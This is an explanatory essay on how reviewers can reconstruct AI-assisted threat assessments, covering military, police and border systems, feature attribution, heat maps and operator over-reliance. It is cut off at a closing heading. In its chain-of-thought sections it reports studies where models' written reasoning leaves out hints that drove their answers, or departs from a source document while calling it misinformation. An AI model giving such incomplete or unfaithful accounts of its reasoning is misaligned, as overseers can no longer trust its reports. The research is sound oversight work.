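# Explanations, Confirmation Steps and Logs as a Basis for Reviewing AI-Assisted Threat Assessments

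## Threat assessment systems and what a later reviewer must establish

A threat assessment system is software that scores or ranks people, objects or places as possible threats, so that a person can decide whether to act. Armed forces use such systems to pick out ships, aircraft and targets on land. Police forces use them to find wanted people in a crowd, and border agencies use them to choose whom or what to inspect. Many are human-supervised, meaning their output has no effect until a person approves it. The operator is the person who sees the output and approves, rejects or escalates it. If the decision turns out badly, or if someone wants to check it, a reviewer has to work out what happened. The reviewer may be an investigator, inspector, auditor or court.

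A common proposal for making such decisions reviewable is to have the system explain its output, require the operator to confirm each step, and log everything. Whether this is enough depends on what the reviewer has to find out, which in turn depends on how these systems work.

### From sensor to action

A threat assessment system takes in data from sensors such as radar and cameras, or from databases such as watchlists. A model turns the data about each person or object into a score. The software compares the score with a threshold that someone chose beforehand and displays an alert if the score is high enough. The operator decides how to interpret the alert, and then somebody acts, for example by stopping a passer-by or sending out a patrol boat. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alerts.

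Military staff call the wider family of such tools decision support systems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts them with weapons that select and attack targets unaided. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill at once, but the same error in a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it, which is why much of any later review concerns the operator.

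Nordic Warden is a military example. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European nations, activated it after damage to the Estlink2 undersea cable in the Baltic at Christmas 2024. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, the system uses several sources, including the position signals that ships broadcast, to calculate the risk that each vessel poses on entering an area of interest. There were 22 such areas at the start. When the system finds a possible risk, it tracks the vessel in real time and immediately warns member nations and NATO allies. Forces News reports that the headquarters at Northwood coordinates the response, which can involve warships, military aircraft and troops. A reviewer would need to know who weighs a warning and who may send a ship, but the government's announcement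 gives no detail on either.

Some systems also carry out part of the action. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how Maven Smart System, the best-known decision support system in the US military, passes target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human approves. The paper reports that 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A reviewer would therefore probably have fewer witnesses, each of whom approved more actions.

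Live facial recognition in London follows the same steps, with faces in place of ships. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), sets out the process. Cameras film people in a public place, and the software converts each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template. It compares that template with those of people on a watchlist and produces a similarity score. A score above a pre-set number triggers an alert. Specially trained officers then examine the images and decide whether the match is viable and whether to act on it. If there is no alert, the software deletes the template immediately. The Metropolitan Police say the system scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and produced 12 false alerts.

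An earlier false alert led to the court case. On 23 February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers who stopped Thompson near London Bridge station doubted that he was the wanted man, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. A record of only the match and the stop would not show their doubt unless someone had written it down.

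### The boat and the six questions

The following invented case will serve as a test for each idea. A coastal station has a model that scores small craft between 0 and 1, using radar tracks, camera images and position broadcasts. One evening it scores a small boat 0.87, which triggers an alert because the threshold is 0.80. The operator approves an interception, and the boat turns out to be a fishing vessel.

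The score can be read as an 87 per cent chance that the boat is a threat only if someone has checked that about 87 in every 100 boats with such scores turned out to be threats. The outcome alone does not show whether the decision was made well, because a station that intercepts on good grounds will sometimes stop the wrong boat, and an operator who approves without looking will sometimes stop the right one. English administrative law, which courts apply when they check the decisions of public bodies, has long distinguished between process and outcome. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) explains that the courts generally ask whether the process behind a decision was correct, not whether the outcome was right. A reviewer of the interception therefore has to reconstruct the process by answering six questions.

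| Question | In the case of the boat |
|---|---|
| What did the station know? | The radar track, images and broadcasts at the time, their quality, and anything the station held but did not use |
| What did the system compute? | The model version, its exact inputs, the score of 0.87 and the threshold of 0.80 |
| What did the operator see? | The alert as it appeared on the screen, with any picture, reasons or warnings, and for how long |
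| What did the operator do, and why? | The approval, any checks before it, and the grounds for it |
| Under what authority? | The rule or order that allowed interceptions, and the operator's power to approve this one |
| What followed? | The orders to the patrol crew, the stop itself, any harm, and any correction afterwards |

Several of these questions have counterparts in the law that Cobbe and colleagues describe. Decision-makers must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information, and not rely on incorrect facts. They may take advice but may not hand the decision over entirely to someone else, which an operator comes close to doing by approving everything that scores above 0.80.

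It can be hard to establish what the station knew. Intelligence analysts often combine findings from colleagues whose sources they may not see, and *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) points out that they can then hardly judge how uncertain the original information was. A tip about smugglers in the area might reach the coastal station this way. What the system computed can also be hard to establish later, because suppliers keep updating models after delivery. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore says that when someone alleges harm, a retrospective investigation needs to find out what the system was and what had changed.

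A reviewer must establish more about authority than whose name is in the log. Van Gerwen and colleagues deal with intelligence, but the clearest breakdown comes from software engineering. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) asks whether an authorisation covers what was released, has the right scope, comes from someone entitled to give it, and was given in the right order relative to the evidence. For the boat, an approval at 21:04 based on an image from 21:06 would fail the last test, however senior the officer. The same six questions arise for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, where far more was at stake.

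### Five properties that a system can have separately

People who write about reviewing AI systems use five words for the properties that would help answer these questions, often as if the words were interchangeable.

A decision has *traceability* if someone can follow it back from its outcome to the data, model, people and authority behind it. Armed forces have made this an official principle for their AI systems. Researchers also use the term decision provenance, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes as covering a decision's effects as well as its inputs. The boat decision could be fully traceable, with every radar return, the model's version number and the operator's name on file, even if nobody can tell why the model gave 0.87 and not 0.60. Links between records also don't show that a decision was justified. Azarang distinguishes traceability, which concerns how things relate,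 from what he calls justifiability, which concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted the step. A reviewer can find that a step was unwarranted only by testing its justifiability.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines *transparency* as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision process and use. London's facial recognition policy is public, and neither side in the High Court disputed that people can read and understand it. Under the policy, police delete footage within 31 days, with some exceptions, and watchlists within 24 hours. Someone who complains two months after a stop can read the rules behind it but may find that the footage has been deleted. Deletion protects the privacy of the millions of people who merely walked past, but it can also make an individual case hard to trace, even when the system's rules are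 transparent.

*Explainability* concerns whether people can see and understand how a system arrives at its output, often while they are using it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, lists "explainable and interpretable" separately from "accountable and transparent". The coastal station might give its operator a clear list of reasons for the alert but keep no copy. The output would be explainable that evening, but nobody could recover the explanation a week later.

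A system is *auditable* if a competent reviewer can obtain the evidence, test it and judge the decision against a standard. Verma and colleagues stress that this does not require the system itself to be transparent or explainable. In the year to September 2025, police in London counted ten people whom facial recognition had falsely flagged, eight of them black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. An auditor can investigate whether errors fall unevenly without knowing how the network works, but needs the alerts, their outcomes and the make-up of the crowd that passed the cameras. Ten cases are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Conversely, a system may be explainable but not auditable. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not get information on how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party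 had supplied it and intellectual property rights protected it, even though the supplier may have been able to explain every figure.

*Accountability* is a relationship between people or institutions. Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as one in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can face consequences without a judgement on its conduct. The London police agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and he withdrew the part of the claim that concerned his own stop. Holgate and Farbey therefore ruled only on a policy that the force adopted seven months after the stop. The settlement was a consequence, but no court judged the match or what the officers did with their doubts.

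A body can also have the power to examine without the power to correct. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for such gaps in 63 public papers and documents on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, the independence of whoever checks the result in 4, and a way for affected people to challenge an action in 1. The sample leaned towards technically detailed documents, and developers may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such controls are in practice. They are consistent with the paper's main point that a log can be evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself.

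### The proposal as an argument

The proposal to rely on explanations, confirmations and logs has serious advocates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to require that operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting. They also want it to preserve the model's written reasoning, together with logs, so that outputs are "explainable and auditable". In civilian cybersecurity, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) treats explanations as "evidence of due diligence" and recommends a record of which ones the analyst viewed before acting. Reduced to its bones, the argument runs:

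1. Explanations show the model's reasons.
2. Confirmations show the operator's judgement.
3. Logs preserve both.
4. Therefore a reviewer can review the decision.

The argument has much in its favor, because without records a reviewer must rely on the memories of people who have an interest in the result. But each part of the argument depends on an unstated premise.

Explanations show the model's reasons only if they are faithful, meaning that they report what produced the output, not just something plausible. Suppose the station's screen gave "high speed, no position broadcast" as the reasons for the alert, but the score really came from glare on the water in the camera image. The reviewer would then assess two reasons that played no part in the alert. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognize this problem and suggest that the Pentagon could make faithful reasoning traces a condition of purchase.

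Confirmations rest on the premise that the operator approves only after weighing the evidence, and would have refused if it had pointed the other way. But over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, can leave the same click in the record as careful judgement. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a "passive approver" of what the system recommends.

The line about logs depends on the logs being complete and unaltered. Completeness is hard to achieve because the logs must cover what the operator actually saw as well as what the system computed, and some of the relevant events happen away from the computer. If the operator called a colleague who said that fishing crews often switch off their position signal in that area, the call is part of the decision even if no software recorded it.

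To reach its conclusion, the argument needs its largest assumption, that a review requires only a record of the model's reasons and the operator's judgement. That record covers two of the six questions, what the system computed and what the operator did. A good log can also show what information the station had and what the operator saw. Evidence about authority and consequences is usually in other files. A review also needs a standard to judge by, an independent reviewer with the necessary access, and someone with a duty to act on the findings. Rosen and Anderson-Samways themselves ask for part of this, including mandatory legal reviews and a named individual who is accountable for each engagement.

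Another reason for doubt, from Cobbe and colleagues, is that problems with a decision often begin outside the model, in the purpose an organisation gives it or in its designers' assumptions. At the coastal station, somebody chose 0.80 as the threshold, perhaps months earlier and after trials in waters with few fishing boats. Even if every record from the evening of the interception were accurate and complete, the reviewer would still not know whether a score of 0.87 should have brought the boat to the operator's attention.

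## What an explanation records about the model

The argument for relying on explanations, confirmations and logs starts from the premise that explanations show the model's reasons. In a threat assessment system, the explanations come from an explanation layer, which is often a separate program that engineers attach to a finished model. There are several kinds of explanation layer, and each gives different information about the same score. A reviewer who finds "no transponder signal, heading for the port" in the boat's file has to know which method produced those words before deciding what they prove.

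### Dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a number for its share of the score. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time in random order. Each receives the average amount by which their arrival raises the total. In an explanation, the features take the place of the members and the model's score takes the place of the winnings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the formula for the share of feature i:

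φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that group. The first factor is the probability that, when features are added in random order, exactly those in S come before i. The term v(S) is the score when the model has only the features in S, and the second factor is how much adding feature i changes that score. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.

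Suppose two features of the boat matter: its missing transponder signal (a transponder broadcasts a vessel's identity and position) and its heading toward the port. The model gives 0.30 with neither feature, 0.40 with only the missing signal, 0.50 with only the heading, and 0.87 with both. The features can come in either order, and each order has a weight of one half. The missing signal adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.37 if it comes second, which averages 0.235. The heading adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.47 if it comes second, which averages 0.335. The two shares sum to 0.57, the rise from 0.30 to 0.87.

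These shares show that the heading counted for more than the missing signal, but subtracting a share from the score doesn't show what the boat would have scored without that feature. The model gives the same boat 0.50 with a working transponder, whereas subtracting 0.235 from 0.87 gives 0.635. The results differ because the two features together add 0.27 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula gives half of that extra to each. The shares also don't show that neither feature alone would have triggered an alert at the threshold of 0.80.

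The starting score of 0.30 depends on the baseline, which supplies the values the software substitutes for features it leaves out. The baseline in the calculation above is a boat that has a working transponder and is heading elsewhere. But if most small craft in the area carry no transponder, an engineer could reasonably use one of those instead. The missing signal would then get a share of zero, because the baseline boat would have no signal either, and the heading would get the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.87.

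| Baseline | Baseline score | Share of missing signal | Share of heading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working transponder, heading elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.335 | 0.57 |
| No transponder, heading elsewhere | 0.40 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Working transponder, heading for the port | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| An even mix of the first two | 0.35 | 0.1175 | 0.4025 | 0.52 |

All four rows describe the same model and the same boat. Sarpong and Commey use a similar two-feature example to show that attributions can differ without any of them being wrong, because each is based on a different comparison. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which covers models of physical processes, advises researchers to report the baseline with the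 attribution. The coastal station would have to do the same, because a reviewer cannot interpret a share of 0.235 without knowing what the software compared the boat with.

An attribution also describes only how the model used an input, and the input may be false. If the station's own receiver had failed that evening, the signal would be missing through no fault of the crew, but its share would still be 0.235. The problem is harder with intelligence reports, which agencies often grade with words such as "likely" or "probable". Van Gerwen and colleagues cite research showing that people interpret these words differently even when an agency has defined them. A large share for a smuggling tip would show that the tip raised the score, but not whether its source was reliable.

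### Heat maps, counterfactuals, past cases and rules

For camera images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the score. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover one patch at a time and score the image again. If the brightest area lies on the water beside the boat, the reviewer has good reason to suspect glare. But because a heat map gives only a location, a bright area on the deck may mean that the model responded to the nets, the people or the paint.

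A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the boat would have scored 0.50 and triggered no alert if its transponder had been working. This explanation is more useful to the fishing crew than a share of 0.235. A reviewer who has the model can check it by scoring the altered input.

Such checks can uncover unexpected causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated why Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, misdescribed what a function in a short program did in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts, so the names probably caused it. An investigation of this kind took 5 to 15 experiments and cost one or two dollars. The experiments show that changing the input changes the output,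 but not what happens inside the model in between. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the measured results as ground truth, but not the explanations that their software writes from them.

The station could also show the operator similar past cases, such as the five earlier boats that most resembled this one, with what the patrol found on each. If four were fishing vessels, the operator would have reason to doubt the alert. Whether the cases explain the score depends on how the model works. Facial recognition compares two faces, so the pair of images behind an alert is the explanation for it. A neural network that scores boats does not look up old cases, so a separate search program would pick the examples using its own measure of similarity, and they might be unrelated to the score of 0.87.

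A rule given as an explanation may also differ from how the model reached its output. "Alert if there is no transponder signal and the boat is heading for the port" is the true reason for an alert if the software applies that rule. Often, the rule comes from a surrogate, a simple model that engineers fit to imitate the outputs of a complicated one. The surrogate can match the original model on most boats and still differ on the boat under review.

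*CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) combines several kinds of explanation in a system that detects attacks on the networks controlling solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. The software extracts surrogate rules and also runs SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. It then scores their agreement, with a weight of 0.45 on how much their features overlap, 0.45 on how many of the rules' features are among SHAP's top ones, and 0.10 on whether they agree on direction. Weak agreement and poor surrogate rules reduce confidence in the alert by at most half. A language model receives all this in an "evidence packet", along with outside information about known attacks, and writes a ranked list of possible threats.

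A stored packet of this kind would help a reviewer because it keeps conflicting evidence. It also adds a second confidence score. An alert with an original score of 0.87 could reach the analyst with a score as low as 0.435, so the record has to show which score the analyst saw. The designers chose the weights, as Popoola and colleagues acknowledge. SHAP and the surrogate both approximate the same model, so they can agree and both be wrong about it.

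### Explanations in layers

An operator with half a minute to decide cannot use all the information that an auditor will want a year later. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece, Cerutti and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a military system combine explanations for different people in a single object with three layers. It lists six kinds of recipient, including examiners such as auditors and ombudsmen.

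- **Traceability** links the explanation to the internal states of the model, so that it is not entirely an after-the-fact story. It is meant to show that the system "did the thing right". This is narrower than the traceability of a whole decision, which also covers people and authority.
- **Justification** connects features of the input to the output in terms that make sense to a person, to show that the system "did the right thing" in this case.
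- **Assurance** refers to policy and to the alternatives considered, to give people confidence that the system does the right thing in general.

In their example, a military coalition watches a market through civilian cameras, and software detects what looks like an outbreak of violence. The system then retrieves recent sound recordings from the market, which contain rhythmic chanting. Together, the movement and chanting suggest a harmless local dance. The traceability layer would record which movements looked violent and when they occurred. The justification layer would contain the reason why movement and chanting together indicate a dance, and the assurance layer would show that the system had evaluated both a harmless and an aggressive interpretation.

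For the boat, the first layer might be a heat map and a set of Shapley shares. The second would have to give the reason why a boat without a signal that heads for the port is suspicious, and the third would show that the station had considered fishing vessels. The division helps a reviewer because a fault in one layer need not affect the others. However, Preece and colleagues illustrate the scheme with scenarios and do not test it on users. They define the upper two layers as representations made after the fact, so even a well-written justification is only as reliable as its link to the layer below. They also consider the case where only a person with local knowledge could recognise the dance. The system could then record the decisive reason only if that person wrote it down.

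### Testing for faithfulness

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out requirements for a faithful explanation. The stated reasons must be relevant, meaning that changing them would change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those reasons and not on something else, and the explanation must include all the important causes. They add that the reasoning should be sound, but not as a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. An explanation can meet these requirements while leaving out minor details of the computation.

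Nobody has a list of a neural network's true reasons to check an explanation against, so the tests are indirect. The simplest is to remove what the explanation marks as important. If a heat map highlights the glare, an analyst can black out that patch and score the image again. If the score stays at 0.87, that is strong evidence against the map. A fall is harder to interpret, because the model was probably not trained on pictures of the sea with a black rectangle, and the rectangle itself may have lowered the score. One remedy, known as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to delete the supposedly important features from all the training data and train a new model. If the new model performs just as well, the features were not needed. But this result applies to the new model, and the reviewer needs to know about the one that scored the boat.

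Another test checks the explanation method itself. An analyst replaces the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones and produces the heat map again. If the map looks much the same, it cannot depend on anything the model learned, and may only show the outlines of objects in the picture. Sarpong and Commey list failing such checks as a common problem of attribution methods. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong place.

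Analysts can also compare methods. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six attribution methods across four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features, for the same prediction, was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The methods may use different baselines or different definitions of a missing feature, so disagreement does not show which method is wrong, or that any is. Agreement would be some reassurance, but a reviewer cannot assume that the majority of methods is right. Sarpong and Commey also cite work showing that people can deliberately produce almost any attribution map while hardly changing the prediction, which matters if the supplier of a system also supplies its explanations.

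A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript of a language model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied, whichever of three AI families the agent came from. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and then looked for it. One reason for the failure was that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

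The result comes from language models, not ship detectors, so it does not carry over directly to heat maps or SHAP. It is still a reason for buyers of explanation software to be cautious, because a tool that finds a planted fault in a demonstration may not be able to explain an ordinary mistake.

### When the model writes its own reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This is the explanation that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve. It appeals to reviewers because it reads like a witness statement, but it may omit what drove the answer.

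Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested this, and Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes and extends the method. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 per cent of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent.

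Young applied the method to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases a hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for one model to 89.9 per cent for another. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 79.4 per cent for hints that came from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9 per cent for an expert's opinion, and 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. The last two have counterparts in threat assessment, where a file may contain a senior officer's suspicion or last week's assessment of the same boat. A reviewer would particularly want to know if either had changed the score.

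The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's tests, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model as possible reasons. A second automatic grader gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent for the same responses. The models tested are also older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, and none was assessing threats. The studies therefore show that omissions are common and that their frequency varies between models, but they don't give an error rate for any system in service.

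These models produce working text before a separate answer for the user. Using a keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A keyword search is crude, because a text can mention a hint without relying on it. Even so, a station that kept only the final answer would probably lose much of the evidence of what had influenced the model.

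Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. They replaced texts that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed the model's answer in more than a fifth of cases, so the texts had contributed to those answers. They also had the models write many texts for each question. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts would mention it came close to 90 per cent for one of the three small models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in data tags or in marks beside the answers.

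Their objection is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning. The objection helps a reviewer less than a researcher, because the file on the boat contains one text, not 16. If that text leaves out the senior officer's suspicion, the reviewer will miss it, whether the text is called "unfaithful" or "incomplete".

One plausible reason the text differs from the computation is that a network does many things in parallel, while a text presents one step after another. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of the network showed that it combined a rough estimate, based on something like a memorised table, with other calculations. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

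A model's written steps probably matter more to its answer when it needs them to solve the problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises work in which the text had a stronger effect on the answer for computationally heavier problems and in models trained specifically to reason. On easier problems, the text may contribute little or nothing to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a finding that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports experiments with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes used before the model started writing predicted whether it would use a hint just as well as an AI monitor that read the entire text. Combining a missing signal with a heading is not a hard problem, so a fluent paragraph about the boat could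 easily have had little effect on the model's answer.

Reasoning that looks responsible can mislead as well. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to follow a source document but departed from it. In 65.1 per cent of the texts from Claude Sonnet, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then did not follow it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. If an analyst asked for a summary of an informant's report, either failure could leave out a claim. The first is visible in the text, but a reviewer will recognise it as a departure only if the record includes the original instruction.

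Barez and colleagues think written reasoning is worth keeping because it can help people monitor a model for bad behaviour, but they object to people relying on it without checking. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and found that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text is a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did so.

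### Explanations stored at the time and explanations made later

An explanation in the file may date from the evening of the interception, or the reviewer may have generated it months later. Only an explanation stored at the time, together with a record that the system displayed it, can show what reasons the operator had. A later explanation can still help the reviewer understand the model if the same model and inputs are available.

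Even then, the two may not match. Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every possible group of features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, programs such as SHAP estimate the values from samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran the program repeatedly on the same model and input. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The top three reasons in the first run were the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credit. The second run gave three different reasons for the same refusal: savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

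The problem was worse on some datasets than others. For one type of neural network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading reason differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual leading reason kept first place in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. Replacing the random sample of comparison cases with a fixed summary of the data made the runs more consistent, but the top three reasons often differed from those calculated with all the data.

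The operator's screen may list the missing signal first and the reviewer's rerun may list the heading first even if nobody has tampered with the file. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation program many times and reporting the spread of results. With the stored explanation, the station would need to keep the baseline or the comparison cases, the settings and the version of the program. Saving the random seed, the number that normally makes a program repeat its random choices, may not be enough, because one of SHAP's seeds had no effect in some of their tests.

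The difference is greater with a language model. If a reviewer asks it in March why it flagged a boat in January, it produces a new text, which may reflect the question as much as the original reasons. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that institutions need a record of reasoning "as it occurred, not a summary constructed afterward". Recording the explanation at the time prevents anyone from fitting it to the outcome once the boat has turned out to be a fishing vessel, but it does not make the explanation faithful. In the hint experiments, the models wrote their reasoning before they answered, and much of it still left out the hint.

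A later explanation lets the reviewer choose the question. The station's software may have compared the boat with an average vessel, while the reviewer wants to compare it with local fishing boats, or to see how the model's output changes without the glare. Both the original explanation and the later one belong in the file, dated and labelled to distinguish them.

### Models that a reviewer can read

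The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that in high-stakes settings people should avoid the whole problem by using models that humans can understand directly, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The two-feature boat model is a good example. Let T be 1 if the transponder signal is missing and H be 1 if the boat is heading for the port, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then:

score = 0.30 + 0.10 × T + 0.20 × H + 0.27 × T × H

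This formula is both the model and its explanation, so the reviewer needs no baseline, sampling or test of faithfulness. The reviewer can also challenge its terms. A missing signal adds 0.10 to the score of a boat heading elsewhere but 0.37 to the score of a boat heading for the port, and someone at the station should be able to explain why. Shapley shares hide this difference because they divide the extra 0.27 between the two features.

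The standard reply is that this works only for inputs that mean something to a person before any model uses them, such as a transponder signal, a speed or a heading. A single pixel has no such meaning, and a formula with a term for each of a million pixels would be no easier to understand than a neural network. Researchers have tried to make large networks more readable, for example by forcing most of their internal connections to zero. Barez and colleagues report that this makes circuits easier to identify but lowers performance. Making up the loss would take far larger models, which they call impractical for modern language models at present.

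The reply is convincing for images, sound and free text, but much weaker for the tables of tracks and signals that make up a good part of a coastal station's data. For those tables, the station can compare a readable model with the opaque one by running both on the same past boats and counting missed threats and false alerts. If the difference is small, the opaque model is hard to justify.

Preece and colleagues mention systems that combine the two, in which a neural network processes the raw data and passes its findings to a program that applies explicit rules. At the station, a network could report whether the camera image contained fishing gear, and a short formula could use that answer along with the signal and the heading. The reviewer could then compare the photograph with the network's report. If nets were plainly visible and the system had recorded "no fishing gear", the reviewer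 would know that the error came from the network, even if nobody could explain why it had missed the nets.

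## How explanations and confirmation steps affect the operator's judgement

Even a faithful explanation helps at the moment of decision only if the operator reads it, understands it and still notices when the system is wrong. Researchers test this by giving people a task with known answers, along with advice that is wrong on some items. They then count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and how often they reject correct advice (under-reliance).

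### Explanations for security alerts

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used a task close to threat assessment. Fifty-seven people with some experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts from software that looked for cyberattacks on drones, and judged whether its verdict on each was right. The researchers chose the alerts so that 14 verdicts were right and 6 were wrong, and so that the software's stated confidence did not indicate which verdicts were right.

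A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard with Shapley shares, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The rest could ask a chatbot questions, and it drew on the same evidence but answered in ordinary sentences. The researchers recorded each participant's judgement before and after they used the interface.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
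|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Corrected a wrong first judgement when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Final judgement was correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Accuracy rose with both kinds of explanation, but the chatbot group scored only one percentage point above the 70 per cent that someone would get by accepting every verdict. On average, they agreed with nearly 18 of the 20 verdicts when only 14 were right, so they must have accepted almost four of the six wrong ones.

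The chatbot group still rated their explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group did, 4.10 against 3.90. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences make it easier to accept advice without looking at the underlying data. The evidence that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard is weaker than the evidence that both kinds of explanation increased agreement, because each group had 19 people and the statistical tests only compared all three groups at once.

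The style of explanation also affected accuracy in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted 16 alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with four alerts in each of four styles. They were right 65 per cent of the time when the screen showed only a confidence bar, and 71 per cent when it gave two or three sentences of reasons. With counterfactuals, such as a statement that the alert would rank lower if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats, they were right 78 per cent of the time. With a confidence bar and written reasons on request, they were right 82 per cent of the time, but the difference between these last two styles could be chance.

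Participants needed 21.2 seconds per alert with counterfactuals, compared with 16.7 with written reasons, and rated the mental workload at 58 out of 100 instead of 42. They read the written reasons quickly, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Each accuracy figure is based on only 96 decisions. The experiment didn't test alerts without explanations, so it can't show that any of the four explanation styles is better than an alert with no explanation.

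Both experiments give some reason to prefer explanations that an operator can test over ones they can only read. At the coastal station, a control that lets the operator switch the missing transponder signal on and off and see the new score would probably be safer than a paragraph about suspicious vessels.

### How often anyone tests explanations on people

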